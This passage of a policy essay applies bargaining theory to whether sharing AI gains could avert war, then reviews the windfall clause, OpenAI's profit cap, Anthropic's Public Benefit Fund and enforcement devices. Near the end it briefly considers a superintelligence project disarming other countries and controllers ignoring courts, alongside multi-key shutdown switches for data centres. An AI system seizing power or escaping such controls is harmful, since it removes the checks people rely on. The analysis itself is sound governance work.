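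Rival states could in principle share what they know about their strength, but each gains by exaggerating it. Fearon describes the negotiations before the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. The Japanese knew from good intelligence that they were stronger than the Russians believed. The Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and if the Japanese had explained how they planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

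A state can also choose to risk war by making a low offer. Suppose B is dividing $100 with A and thinks there is a 25% chance that A is strong enough to win a war four times out of five, and a 75% chance that the two are equally strong. An offer of $60 would satisfy A in either case and leave B with $40. An offer of $30 would satisfy A only if the two are equally strong. B would then keep $70 three times out of four and otherwise fight a war worth nothing to it, for an average of $52.50. B therefore makes the low offer, despite the 25% chance of war.

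AI may make governments misjudge each other's strength more often. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a secret cyberattack might have crippled one side before a confrontation began. They also mention that advanced AI could help states monitor arms agreements. Promising to share money would not help either government judge the other's strength, but very rich governments that cared little about an extra dollar would have less reason to risk war by making a low offer.

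Sometimes the sides can't divide what they want. Two princes can't both sit on one throne, and perhaps only one government can control the first superintelligence. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, since the side that gets the throne can pay the other, or the two can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) treats indivisible stakes as a form of the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. In an example where two equal sides fight over something indivisible worth $100, each expects $30 after the costs of war, but each would expect $50 from a coin toss. A better option than war therefore always exists, but the loser of the toss may refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

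### When a rival is about to pull ahead

The commitment problem is most serious when power is shifting quickly. Suppose A and B divide an income of $100 a year. They are equally strong today, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the income. Next year A will have superintelligence and from then on would win a war 95% of the time.

If B attacks now, it can expect half of the remaining $80, or $40 a year. If B waits, A could hand over the entire $100 this year to keep the peace. From next year, however, A can expect $76 a year from a war (95% of $80) and will accept no less, so B can keep at most $24. Suppose each state counts a dollar next year as worth 95 cents today. Attacking is worth $800 to B ($40 × 20) and waiting is worth $556 ($100 + $24 × 19), so B attacks, although both sides could do better without a war.

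B would wait if it were sure of getting $37 a year from next year on. A would pay that to avoid a war now, since it would keep $63 a year instead of the $40 it expects from fighting. But next year A will be able to cut the payment to $24, and B will have no good response. Even if A promised half the income, B would wait only if it thought there was at least a 49% chance that A would keep its word.

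Powell derived a general condition for states that care about later years nearly as much as this one. Let *d* be the fraction of the income that war destroys and Δ the rise in the rival's chance of winning. Attacking early gains the weaker-growing state Δ(1 − *d*) and costs *d*, so it attacks if

Δ > *d* / (1 − *d*).

If war destroys a tenth of everything, a rise of about 11 percentage points in the rival's chances of winning makes attacking rational. If it destroys a fifth, the rise must exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough. So a government might rationally sabotage a data centre to stop a fairly small shift in power, but would not start a war that ruined both countries.

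A slower shift also makes peace easier. In the example, if A's advantage took five years to arrive instead of one, A could give B the whole income every year until then, and B would do slightly better by keeping the peace. Gradual progress towards superintelligence would give states time to make such payments, but a sudden breakthrough would not.

Growth could also help if a war would prevent it. Suppose A's superintelligence will enlarge the economy next year, but an attack by B would permanently prevent this. If B can still keep 24% of the income, it will wait as long as the economy grows by a little over half. If A drives the hardest bargain it can and leaves B only the 4% it could get by fighting then, the economy must grow about ninefold for B to wait. If B can count on only 1%, the economy must grow 37-fold.

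This is the strongest argument that sharing prevents war, since it shows that a modest share of a vast economy can be worth more than half of today's. But it assumes that B would not build superintelligence after winning. If B would, the winner owns the larger economy, and growth doesn't reduce the temptation to attack. B also has to believe the growth will happen, as in Drexler's argument. Fearon argued that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and money may not make that peace tolerable.

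### Striking first and standing guard

Sometimes moving first gives the attacker an advantage. Suppose each side in Fearon's $100 example would win 60% of the time if it attacked and 40% if it was attacked. Each side then needs at least $40 from a peaceful division to have no reason to attack. If the odds are 70% and 30%, each needs at least $50, so only an equal split works. With any larger advantage, no division is stable, although both sides would still prefer peace to a war in which neither moved first. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

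Guarding against betrayal is expensive too. Suppose the two states split the $100 equally, but each must spend $15 a year on forces to deter the other. Peace then leaves each with $35 a year, while a war that destroyed a fifth of the income would be worth $40 a year to each, because the winner would no longer need those forces. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A generous split doesn't solve this problem unless it also lets both sides spend less on defence.

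### Whether governments would attack over superintelligence

No government has yet gone to war to stop a rival's AI project. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that one would. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a determined rival. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could destroy far more than half of what they were fighting over. In that case, Powell's condition implies that neither should start one.

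But states sometimes risk nuclear war without intending to fight one, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take that risk if it saw a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would remove the threat of retaliation that makes nuclear war so dangerous to start. In a more recent essay that Rendall and colleagues cite, Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat attempts to find these weapons.

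States are most tempted to race and to go to war at different times. Roussel and colleagues found that states are most inclined to race when they are nearly level, because a little extra effort can then decide the winner. A preventive attack becomes attractive when a state sees that it is about to fall behind permanently. An agreement to share gains might therefore calm the race early on but fail to prevent an attack once one state starts to pull ahead.

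### What the ruler stands to gain

Whoever decides to go to war may gain from it even if it harms the country. Powell modelled a state with two factions, where the one in power keeps most of the income but must give the other a minimum share. Suppose the ruling faction keeps 80% and the opposition gets 20%. Under a peaceful deal, the ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power. If it fights, it has a 50% chance of winning, and victory would guarantee that it stays in power. War destroys a fifth of the prize.

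Two states can divide $100 peacefully or fight a war that gives each an even chance of winning $80. In one of them, the ruling faction is equally likely to end up with 80% or 20% of what the country gets in peace, so it expects $25 from an equal division. It expects $32 from war, because it would get 80% of the $80 if its country won. It would therefore agree to peace only if the country got at least $64. The other state expects $40 from war, so it would concede no more than $60. The two states fight, although the faction's country as a whole would have been better off with an equal division.

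A guaranteed minimum share of income inside the country can prevent this war. If the opposition were entitled to slightly more than a quarter of the income instead of a fifth, holding office would be worth less, and a deal would become possible. This works only if the ruler mainly wants money. A ruler who expects prison after losing office would need a different guarantee.

### Why elites extended the vote

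Commitment problems also arise in domestic politics. In the nineteenth century, most Western countries gave the vote to people their elites had previously excluded, and the new voters then supported large programmes of redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites extended the vote because they feared revolution, and that paying the poor while keeping power would not have been enough because a payment made now could not guarantee payments later.

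Suppose the poor normally receive 10 a year, and a revolution would give them 20 a year permanently. They can organise a revolt only in a crisis, which comes about one year in ten. The elite can pay them an extra 40 during a crisis, but has no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. If the poor value each year's income at 95% of the previous year's, a revolt is worth 400 to them. Their normal income plus the payment in this crisis and every later one is worth only 316, so they revolt. If the elite instead gives them the vote, and they use it to raise their income to 22 every year, that is worth 440 and they stay peaceful.

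The vote is a commitment because it gives the poor power in ordinary years, when they can't threaten anyone. If a crisis came every second year and the other numbers stayed the same, repeated payments would be worth 620 and the elite could keep its monopoly on power. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this might explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

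Later research gives the theory some support. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies near the riots of 1830 were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Paul Castañeda Dower and colleagues studied the local assemblies that Russia created in the 1860s and found that peasants received fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often. This fits the prediction that frequent threats make sharing power less necessary.

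Fear of revolt may not fully explain why elites extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson also considered what they called the Enlightenment view, that elites' values had changed. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, argued that much of the British elite stood to gain from a wider electorate, because politicians who had to win over many voters would spend less on favours and more on public goods such as clean water and sewers. On this account, reform didn't require a threat of revolt from the poor.

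Applied to superintelligence, the theory suggests that a promise of future income is weakest when its recipients are about to lose their bargaining power. Strikes work today because employers need the workers. Once machines do the work, a company or state may have little to fear from people who have lost their income. The vote may not protect them permanently either, because elites who have conceded democracy may still get a chance to mount a coup, as Acemoglu and Robinson point out in *A Theory of Political Transitions*. If advanced AI made coups easier, people would need more than the vote to protect their share, such as control over the AI systems or the forces that guard those systems.

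### Power and money in civil war settlements

Civil wars provide a test, because many end with agreements to share power, wealth or both. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon explained some long civil wars by arguing that the government can't promise not to turn on rebels after they disarm. But he acknowledged that this explanation has difficulty accounting for how often such wars end in negotiated settlements. The terms of those settlements could show how the two sides came to trust each other enough to stop fighting.

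In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many of four things the sides agreed to share: political office, command of the army, control of territory, and wealth. Peace was more likely to last when the sides agreed to share more of these. This result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing wealth, because the count gives every kind of sharing equal weight. Enemies who were already willing to compromise may also have signed broader agreements.

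Studies of wealth sharing alone have been less encouraging. In *Sharing the Wealth*, Binningsbø and Rustad (2012) judged the evidence inconclusive on whether it brings lasting peace. They criticised earlier studies for defining wealth sharing poorly and for covering only some of the countries that had emerged from civil war. They proposed separately studying each way governments manage natural resources, since a share of oil revenue is a different concession from a local say over drilling.

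Sharing revenue was not enough to end the war in the Indonesian province of Aceh. Separatists had been fighting there since 1976, partly over the province's natural gas. In 2001 the Indonesian parliament passed a law entitling Aceh to 70% of its oil and gas revenue, but the war continued. The peace agreement of 2005 offered the same 70%. It also allowed local political parties, withdrew many government troops, gave the rebels an amnesty and brought in foreign monitors. The rebels disarmed, and a former rebel won the governorship the following year. Since the share of revenue had not changed, it can't explain why the second offer succeeded. The political terms probably helped, but so did a military offensive that had weakened the rebels, and the tsunami of December 2004, which devastated the province and put both sides under international pressure to settle.

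Sharing power doesn't always work either. *Resources and Peace*, a project at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, lists Cyprus and Lebanon as places where it failed. Whether the parties carry out an agreement may matter more than what they sign. In *From Words to Deeds* (2008), Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson found that peace lasted longer when the parties carried out the military and territorial parts of an agreement, while seats in government made no clear difference. Cabinet seats are easy to give and take back, but merging two armies or handing over a region is a sacrifice for a government and hard to reverse, so it gives former enemies better reason to believe the promise.

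### Jobs, cash and insurgents

Money can also reduce violence by making people less willing to join an armed group. India's rural employment guarantee, which parliament passed in 2005, entitles each rural household to 100 days of paid work a year at the minimum wage. Thiemo Fetzer, in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (2020), studied its effect on the Maoist insurgency in central and eastern India. Before the programme, violence rose after poor monsoons cut farm incomes. Once the programme had reached a district, poor monsoons had much less effect on violence. Fetzer concluded that the guarantee worked as insurance and had persistently lowered conflict.

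This is good evidence for an income floor rather than a higher average income, since the guarantee mattered most when other income failed. But the guarantee may also increase violence at first. *Guns and Butter?* (2017), by Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann, compared districts that narrowly qualified for early entry to the programme with districts that narrowly missed it. Violence rose in the short run in the districts that qualified, including police attacks on insurgents and insurgent attacks on civilians. Khanna and Zimmermann suggest that villagers began to give the police more information, which made the police more effective and led insurgents to retaliate.

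Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston found even sharper differences between two programmes in the Philippines. *Aid Under Fire* (2014) examined a scheme that gave poor municipalities money for small public works, such as roads and water supplies, which villagers chose at public meetings. The government used a poverty threshold to decide which municipalities could take part, and those that narrowly qualified suffered many more casualties than those that narrowly missed out. Insurgents started most of the additional fighting while officials were still preparing the projects. The researchers think the insurgents wanted to sabotage the scheme because its success would have reduced their support.

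Their later study, *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence* (2016), looked at payments to poor families who kept their children in school and took them for health checks. An experiment had assigned the payments to villages at random, and the villages that received them had substantially fewer violent incidents and less insurgent influence than the others. One plausible reason the two programmes had different results is that armed groups can attack a building site or a public meeting more easily than payments made directly to families. The programmes differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation.

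These findings favour direct payments over projects if someone powerful would lose from the sharing. They also show that universal benefit can create enemies, because a movement or government that depends on people's poverty for support may attack whoever offers to relieve that poverty.

Taking a benefit away can also provoke unrest. In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth compared government budgets with riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in Europe between 1919 and 2008. Unrest was more common after spending cuts, even allowing for the state of the economy, whereas tax rises had little effect. Cuts were less likely to lead to unrest in countries where other institutions limited the power of the executive. These correlations can't rule out every other cause, but they suggest that a government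 that promised a generous minimum benefit and later had to reduce it could face more anger than one that had promised less. They also suggest that people tolerate a loss better when somebody can hold the government to account for it.

### A share of wealth or a share of power

The evidence favours giving a share of power to states and groups that could start a war. Money seems more useful for reducing the number of people willing to fight for them. The Indian and Philippine programmes paid individual households, which had no armies and did not need the power to enforce a treaty. The Indonesian government faced an organised enemy, and its offer of revenue did not end the war until it came with political rights and outside monitors.

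The theory leads to the same conclusion. In the example of the two states, B attacks because it can't stop A from cutting the payments later. A larger promise would not change that, but A could give up some of the power that would let it break its word. Similarly, Fearon noted that when a European state gained territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, it was sometimes expected to let its rivals make gains as well, so that they would have less reason to attack it. For superintelligence, the equivalent might be the veto or joint control that losing states would want anyway, or a rival's inspectors inside the data centre. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, which would remove much of the problem, but no such method exists yet.

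Power is harder to share than money, because transferring it can cause the conflict the transfer was meant to prevent. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland that he thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid. Powell found that such concessions lead to war only if one of them changes the balance of power by a large amount at once. An AI leader that gave a rival a complete copy of its most capable model might cause that kind of change. If it instead gave the rival access to its data centre in stages, with inspections at each stage, either side could stop before giving too much away.

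The United States and China could also agree to control superintelligence jointly, avoid a war and divide the gains between themselves. The girl in Azerbaijan would then be safer but no richer.

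## Pledges made so far and whether they can be enforced

AI companies and American politicians have started to promise or propose a share of the gains from AI. None of their plans guarantees anyone a minimum income or gives a person in Azerbaijan, for example, a payment they could claim in court. OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits was the promise best suited to a world transformed by superintelligence, but OpenAI abolished the cap in 2025, while the company was still making losses.

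### The windfall clause

A company could bind itself to give away extreme profits before it earns any. Bostrom mentioned this kind of promise, a windfall clause, in 2014, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) set out terms for it. The paper measures profits as a share of world output, so that inflation and ordinary growth would not trigger the promise. The table shows its illustrative scale, with dollar amounts based on this year's world output of $126 trillion.

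| Profits as a share of world output | Profits in 2026 dollars | Share owed on profits within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

The bands work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits within its band, so a company always keeps more by earning more. Suppose a company makes $3 trillion in profit in a year. It owes nothing on the first $126 billion, 1% of the next $1.13 trillion ($11 billion) and 20% of the remaining $1.74 trillion ($348 billion). The total is $359 billion, or 12% of its profits, which would come to $43 for each person in the world.

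When the proposal appeared, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% band. A company with profits equal to 16% of world output would owe 5% of world output, which would pay for the $40,000 floor if the economy were 53 times as large as today's. Even then, companies that adopted the clause would be promising only a fraction of their profits and would not be guaranteeing the floor.

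The 1% band would raise little money, but it would get companies used to paying and give the organisations that distribute the money time to learn how. It would also make the pledge easier to enforce in court, because a company that had paid for years could hardly argue that it never meant the promise to be binding.

O'Keefe and colleagues left open who would get the money. They leaned towards spending it worldwide, but doubted that equal payments to everyone should be the whole plan, because some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, seem to do more good per dollar than cash. That is a sound way to spend a charitable gift but a poor way to pay compensation, because if the builders owe the girl something for endangering her, preventing malaria in another country doesn't compensate her.

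### Whether a company may legally sign

Company directors must act in the company's interest, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach of that duty. Many large American companies fall under Delaware law, where courts usually defer to directors' judgement but require gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, the courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, which is 10% of taxable income. In the only case on this point, they allowed a museum gift that the parties valued at between 7% and 17% of the company's net income.

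O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare the clause to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been excessive pay for the head of a small company if anyone had known in 2005 what the options would be worth.

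*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. The expected cost today is about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. A big company could justify spending that much on goodwill.

This argument gets weaker as superintelligence gets closer. By the same method, a company with a one-in-five chance of owing the same amount from 2032 would face an expected cost of about $520 billion, which few directors could defend as a modest gift. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore call the project time-sensitive. A public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a social purpose alongside profit, would have more freedom to sign late.

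A shareholder might also sue after the windfall arrived. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a Delaware court would refuse to stop the payments, because the organisations due to receive them would have their own contractual rights.

### The weaknesses its inventors listed

O'Keefe and colleagues were not very confident that companies should adopt the Windfall Clause. They thought a signatory might try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary or distributing them as dividends before the clause applied, but that careful drafting and existing law could prevent both. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed wouldn't avoid the obligation either. If the clause takes two-thirds of the profits from an AI worth $3 trillion, selling it at full price counts as $3 trillion of profit, and the signatory owes $2 trillion.

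They found it harder to answer the worry that investors would prefer companies that hadn't signed. They tentatively suggest giving the recipients ordinary shares, so the company can still sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on profits. This keeps the company competitive but weakens the promise, since the company can keep adding investors who are paid before the recipients.

The clause also leaves control of the technology in private hands. It might make signatories feel entitled to behave worse elsewhere, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. A signatory with windfall profits could exploit loopholes, win lawsuits, or bribe or threaten officials.

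No leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest with a promise of its own.

### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it committed to using any influence over artificial general intelligence for the benefit of all and declared that its primary duty was to humanity, but it did not pledge a specific sum. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money and capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their stake. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

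In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if their price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

Replacing the profit caps with a 26% stake helps the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company and hurts it if OpenAI builds superintelligence. Suppose the caps had allowed investors $1 trillion in total. If the company paid out $1 trillion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but would get $260 billion from its stake. If the company paid out $100 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $99 trillion under the caps but would get $26 trillion from its stake, plus whatever the extra shares bring. In this example,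 the stake is better only if total payouts are below about $1.35 trillion.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed the restructuring that removed OpenAI's cap on investor returns and let it go ahead. They could negotiate for the public, but people outside the United States had no official with that power. The people the cap was meant to benefit had no contract with OpenAI, so they had no say when the nonprofit and the investors agreed to drop it.

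### Proposals for a public stake

OpenAI has since suggested that the public should own part of the industry. In April 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", as quoted in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). The proposal is addressed to governments, and OpenAI can't create such a fund for a whole country by itself.

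Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on AI companies, payable in shares. It would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, including companies that reach that level later. The fund would pay Americans a 5% annual dividend, a little over $1,000 each, and any growth would pay for housing, education and health care. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public.

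The threshold would give companies near it a strong reason to stop growing or split up, because a company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing and one with $200 million would lose half its stock. The windfall clause avoids this problem.

The plan's two aims could also conflict, because the commission might have to choose between sending cheques and keeping its votes. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its remaining shares every year to keep up the payments. After 14 years, its stake in each company would have fallen from 50% to about 24%.

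Sanders is right that the public can't lose money if AI shares crash, because it would have paid nothing for them, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that companies could challenge a government that took shares on the ground that the Constitution requires compensation. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing Congress, so the question may never reach a court. The article also notes that Norway's national wealth fund, which Sanders admires, can own at most 10% of any company.

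President Trump has shown interest in a smaller version. He described the government buying shares in AI companies as a possible "partnership with the American public", and his administration has already taken stakes in mineral, semiconductor and quantum computing companies. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any AI shares into investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national wealth fund.

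Both Sanders's bill and the administration's ideas would benefit only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, even though everyone else would face the same risk of extinction.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. It listed on the Nasdaq a month later, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company is worth more than $1 trillion, which makes the 5% worth at least $50 billion. Divided among everyone in the world, that is about $6 each, or 30 cents a year at a 5% return. To pay everyone $40,000 a year at that return, the fund would need shares worth $6,640 trillion, about 130,000 times as much.

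Anthropic plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund, but it hasn't promised to pay everyone. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, the company mentioned large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations" as possible uses, and gave AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem that might need bolder measures. In October the plan still needed stockholders' approval, and Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the company had not disclosed who would qualify, when it would pay or how it would govern the fund.

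For every 50% increase in Anthropic's value above a baseline it has not yet disclosed, the board may add another 2% of the shares to the stake. The total depends on how the company counts these increases. If each step is 50% above the previous one, tenfold growth produces five steps and the stake could reach 15%. If each step is half the baseline value, tenfold growth produces 18 steps and the stake could reach 41%. This resembles the rising scale of the windfall clause, except that the board may choose to add nothing.

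Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and the company matches share donations by employees. Including these donations, Anthropic expects about 20% of its shares to go to public purposes. But the founders and employees will choose many of the causes, and none of the donations has to fund a payment to everyone.

Anthropic plans to commit a 5% stake to a "public benefit fund". A limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns will hold the shares, so Anthropic will keep the power to interpret its own promise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead. People who owned the shares could sell them, vote with them or sue over them.

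### Letting the world buy shares

A more modest approach is to let anyone who can pay become an owner. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines one or more companies that develop artificial general intelligence and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals of the host country. The host government regulates the companies for safety but commits not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Anyone might be able to buy shares with one vote each, while shares with ten votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI.

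Bostrom calls the open investment model "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. He mainly wants to compare it with a national project. For this he uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score about 0.96. Worldwide ownership of shares scores about 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal.

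It would still be extremely unequal. A person who can't afford a share gets none. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. Azerbaijan's state oil fund could do this for the girl, but she would then depend on her own government to pass on the gains.

Bostrom's case for the model includes a version of the inducement claim. He reasons that if the gains were vast, one slightly generous owner could provide for everyone, and nobody would need shares. But people might not find this realistic enough to be reassuring, whereas they could watch the price of their shares go up. He thinks seeing that might dissuade some of them from desperate acts, such as sabotage. The claim is plausible for investors and governments with money, the same people he hoped to influence in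 2014, but it doesn't apply to people who own nothing.

Anthropic's listing is a small step towards Bostrom's model, since people abroad can now buy its shares. Some of the largest buyers were its own suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and Broadcom about $1 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Ordinary shareholders also get less control than Bostrom would like. A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

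### The plans compared

| Plan | Who is covered | Payment | Who can cancel it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Potentially everyone, through charities or other distributors | Variable; up to half of the highest profits | No one alone, if courts enforce the contract | No |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Humanity in general, through the nonprofit | Variable; everything above the caps | OpenAI and its investors, if state officials don't object | No, abolished in 2025 |
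| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Causes the foundation chooses | Variable; about 26% of the company in 2025 | The foundation, under state supervision | Yes |
| OpenAI's wealth fund proposal | Citizens of a country that adopts it | Variable; a stake in growth | That country's legislature | No |
| Sanders's bill | Americans | Variable; a little over $1,000 a year at first | Congress | No |
| Trump administration's ideas | American children or the American public | Undecided | The administration or Congress | No |
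| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Groups not yet chosen | Variable; 5% of shares, with optional additions | Anthropic | Announced; details pending |
| Open global investment | Anyone who can buy shares | Variable; depends on shares owned | The host government, by seizing the company | Partly, where companies are listed |

### What could make a promise hold

Most of these promises would be easy to keep today. They will be tested when a company or government can gain a great deal by breaking its word and no longer fears the consequences, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario, which it calls speculative but plausible, in which the first project to build superintelligence automates nearly the whole economy, quickly raises an army and disarms every other country without bloodshed. The project could then decide whether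 to give any power back.

Issuing shares in advance is safer than promising cash later, because the recipients already own something. If they hold the same class of shares as pension funds and billionaires, a company can't cheat them without also cheating investors who can afford to sue. Bostrom relies on this when he argues that wide ownership would give political and economic elites a personal reason to defend everyone's property. But a share only entitles its owner to what the company pays out. The company might keep its profits for its own projects, or issue so many new shares to insiders that the old ones became nearly worthless. Doubling the number of shares this way would cut a 5% stake to 2.5%. Shareholders could sue to stop this, but a ruling would help only if the company still obeyed the courts.

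Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can restrain the company from inside by electing four of the company's seven directors. The trustees are meant to be independent, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies the arrangement by arguing that AI is advancing faster than the laws and norms that restrain other risky industries. Since the board decides whether the Public Benefit Fund gets more shares, the trustees indirectly have a say in how much Anthropic gives away.

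The trustees serve a mission that includes no payment. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trustee could sincerely conclude that spending the money on research would serve this purpose better than sending it to the girl's family.

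All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can also abolish the trust if they agree to. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether a model was safe to release, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their power. Anthropic has planned for some changes of control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that if the trust's special shares passed to somebody who didn't share its mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. These arrangements assume that executives obey the board. If executives controlled a superintelligence and refused to step down, the trustees could only ask a court for help.

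Legislation can bind companies that never volunteered to share, and a government can collect taxes more reliably than a charity can collect on a pledge. But a later legislature can repeal the law, as Canada did with its carbon tax, or let it lapse, as Congress did with help for workers who had lost their jobs to imports. Laws also mostly benefit the country that passes them. A government might come to depend so heavily on one company for revenue and defence that it couldn't risk punishing it. If the government itself controlled the superintelligence, it might no longer need the taxes, labour or consent of the people it had promised to pay.

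A treaty could protect people in other countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes draft treaty text for a joint project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that built a worldwide network of communications satellites. Its member states held shares and had votes in proportion to their investment and use. The United States dominated it at first and gradually gave up power. Forethought thinks most of the benefit would come from a single project that also kept the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Intelsat didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a rival system, though. A country that owned a superintelligence would also lose much less by withdrawing from a treaty than the United States would have lost by leaving Intelsat.

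Physical control over data centres could help enforce a pledge without a court. Bostrom suggests placing some of the company's data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the company's host government broke its word. He also describes remote switches that need signals from several countries. Suppose nine countries each hold a key and the data centres run as long as at least four of them keep sending signals. Any six countries could then shut the data centres down together, but no five could. The switches would no longer deter cheating if the company could quickly build new data centres or remove the switches unnoticed. The host government might also never agree to let other countries shut down its most important technology.

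Recipients could also have the power to enforce a pledge themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the organisations that distribute a windfall a stake in the company and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. An organisation with its own advanced AI could find hidden profits and argue its case on more equal terms. But if the company kept its best system for itself, the organisation would always have the weaker advocate. The recipients who already have power, such as governments with armies or countries that make advanced chips, need a promise least. People without such power would be protected only if their share were tied to that of the powerful recipients, so that the company couldn't cancel it separately.

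Each of these devices depends on somebody being able to penalise the winner, so each fails once the winner can ignore the penalty. Timing therefore matters as much as the choice of device. Under the windfall clause's illustrative scale, a company with profits of $1 trillion would owe less than $9 billion, and large payments would begin only after it had become one of the most powerful organisations in history. A plan could instead require the company to transfer shares, data centres or access to AI earlier, while it still needed investors, customers and the protection of the law. But a winner strong enough to ignore a contract might also be strong enough to take back what it had transferred.

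Bostrom limits his model to the stage before full superintelligence, and hopes that once that stage ends people will see more clearly what to do and have AI advisers. From then on, whether everyone got a share would depend on the wishes of whoever controlled the system, or on the goals its designers had given it. In 2003, Bostrom proposed building philanthropy into those goals.

### Pledges as a defence against regulation

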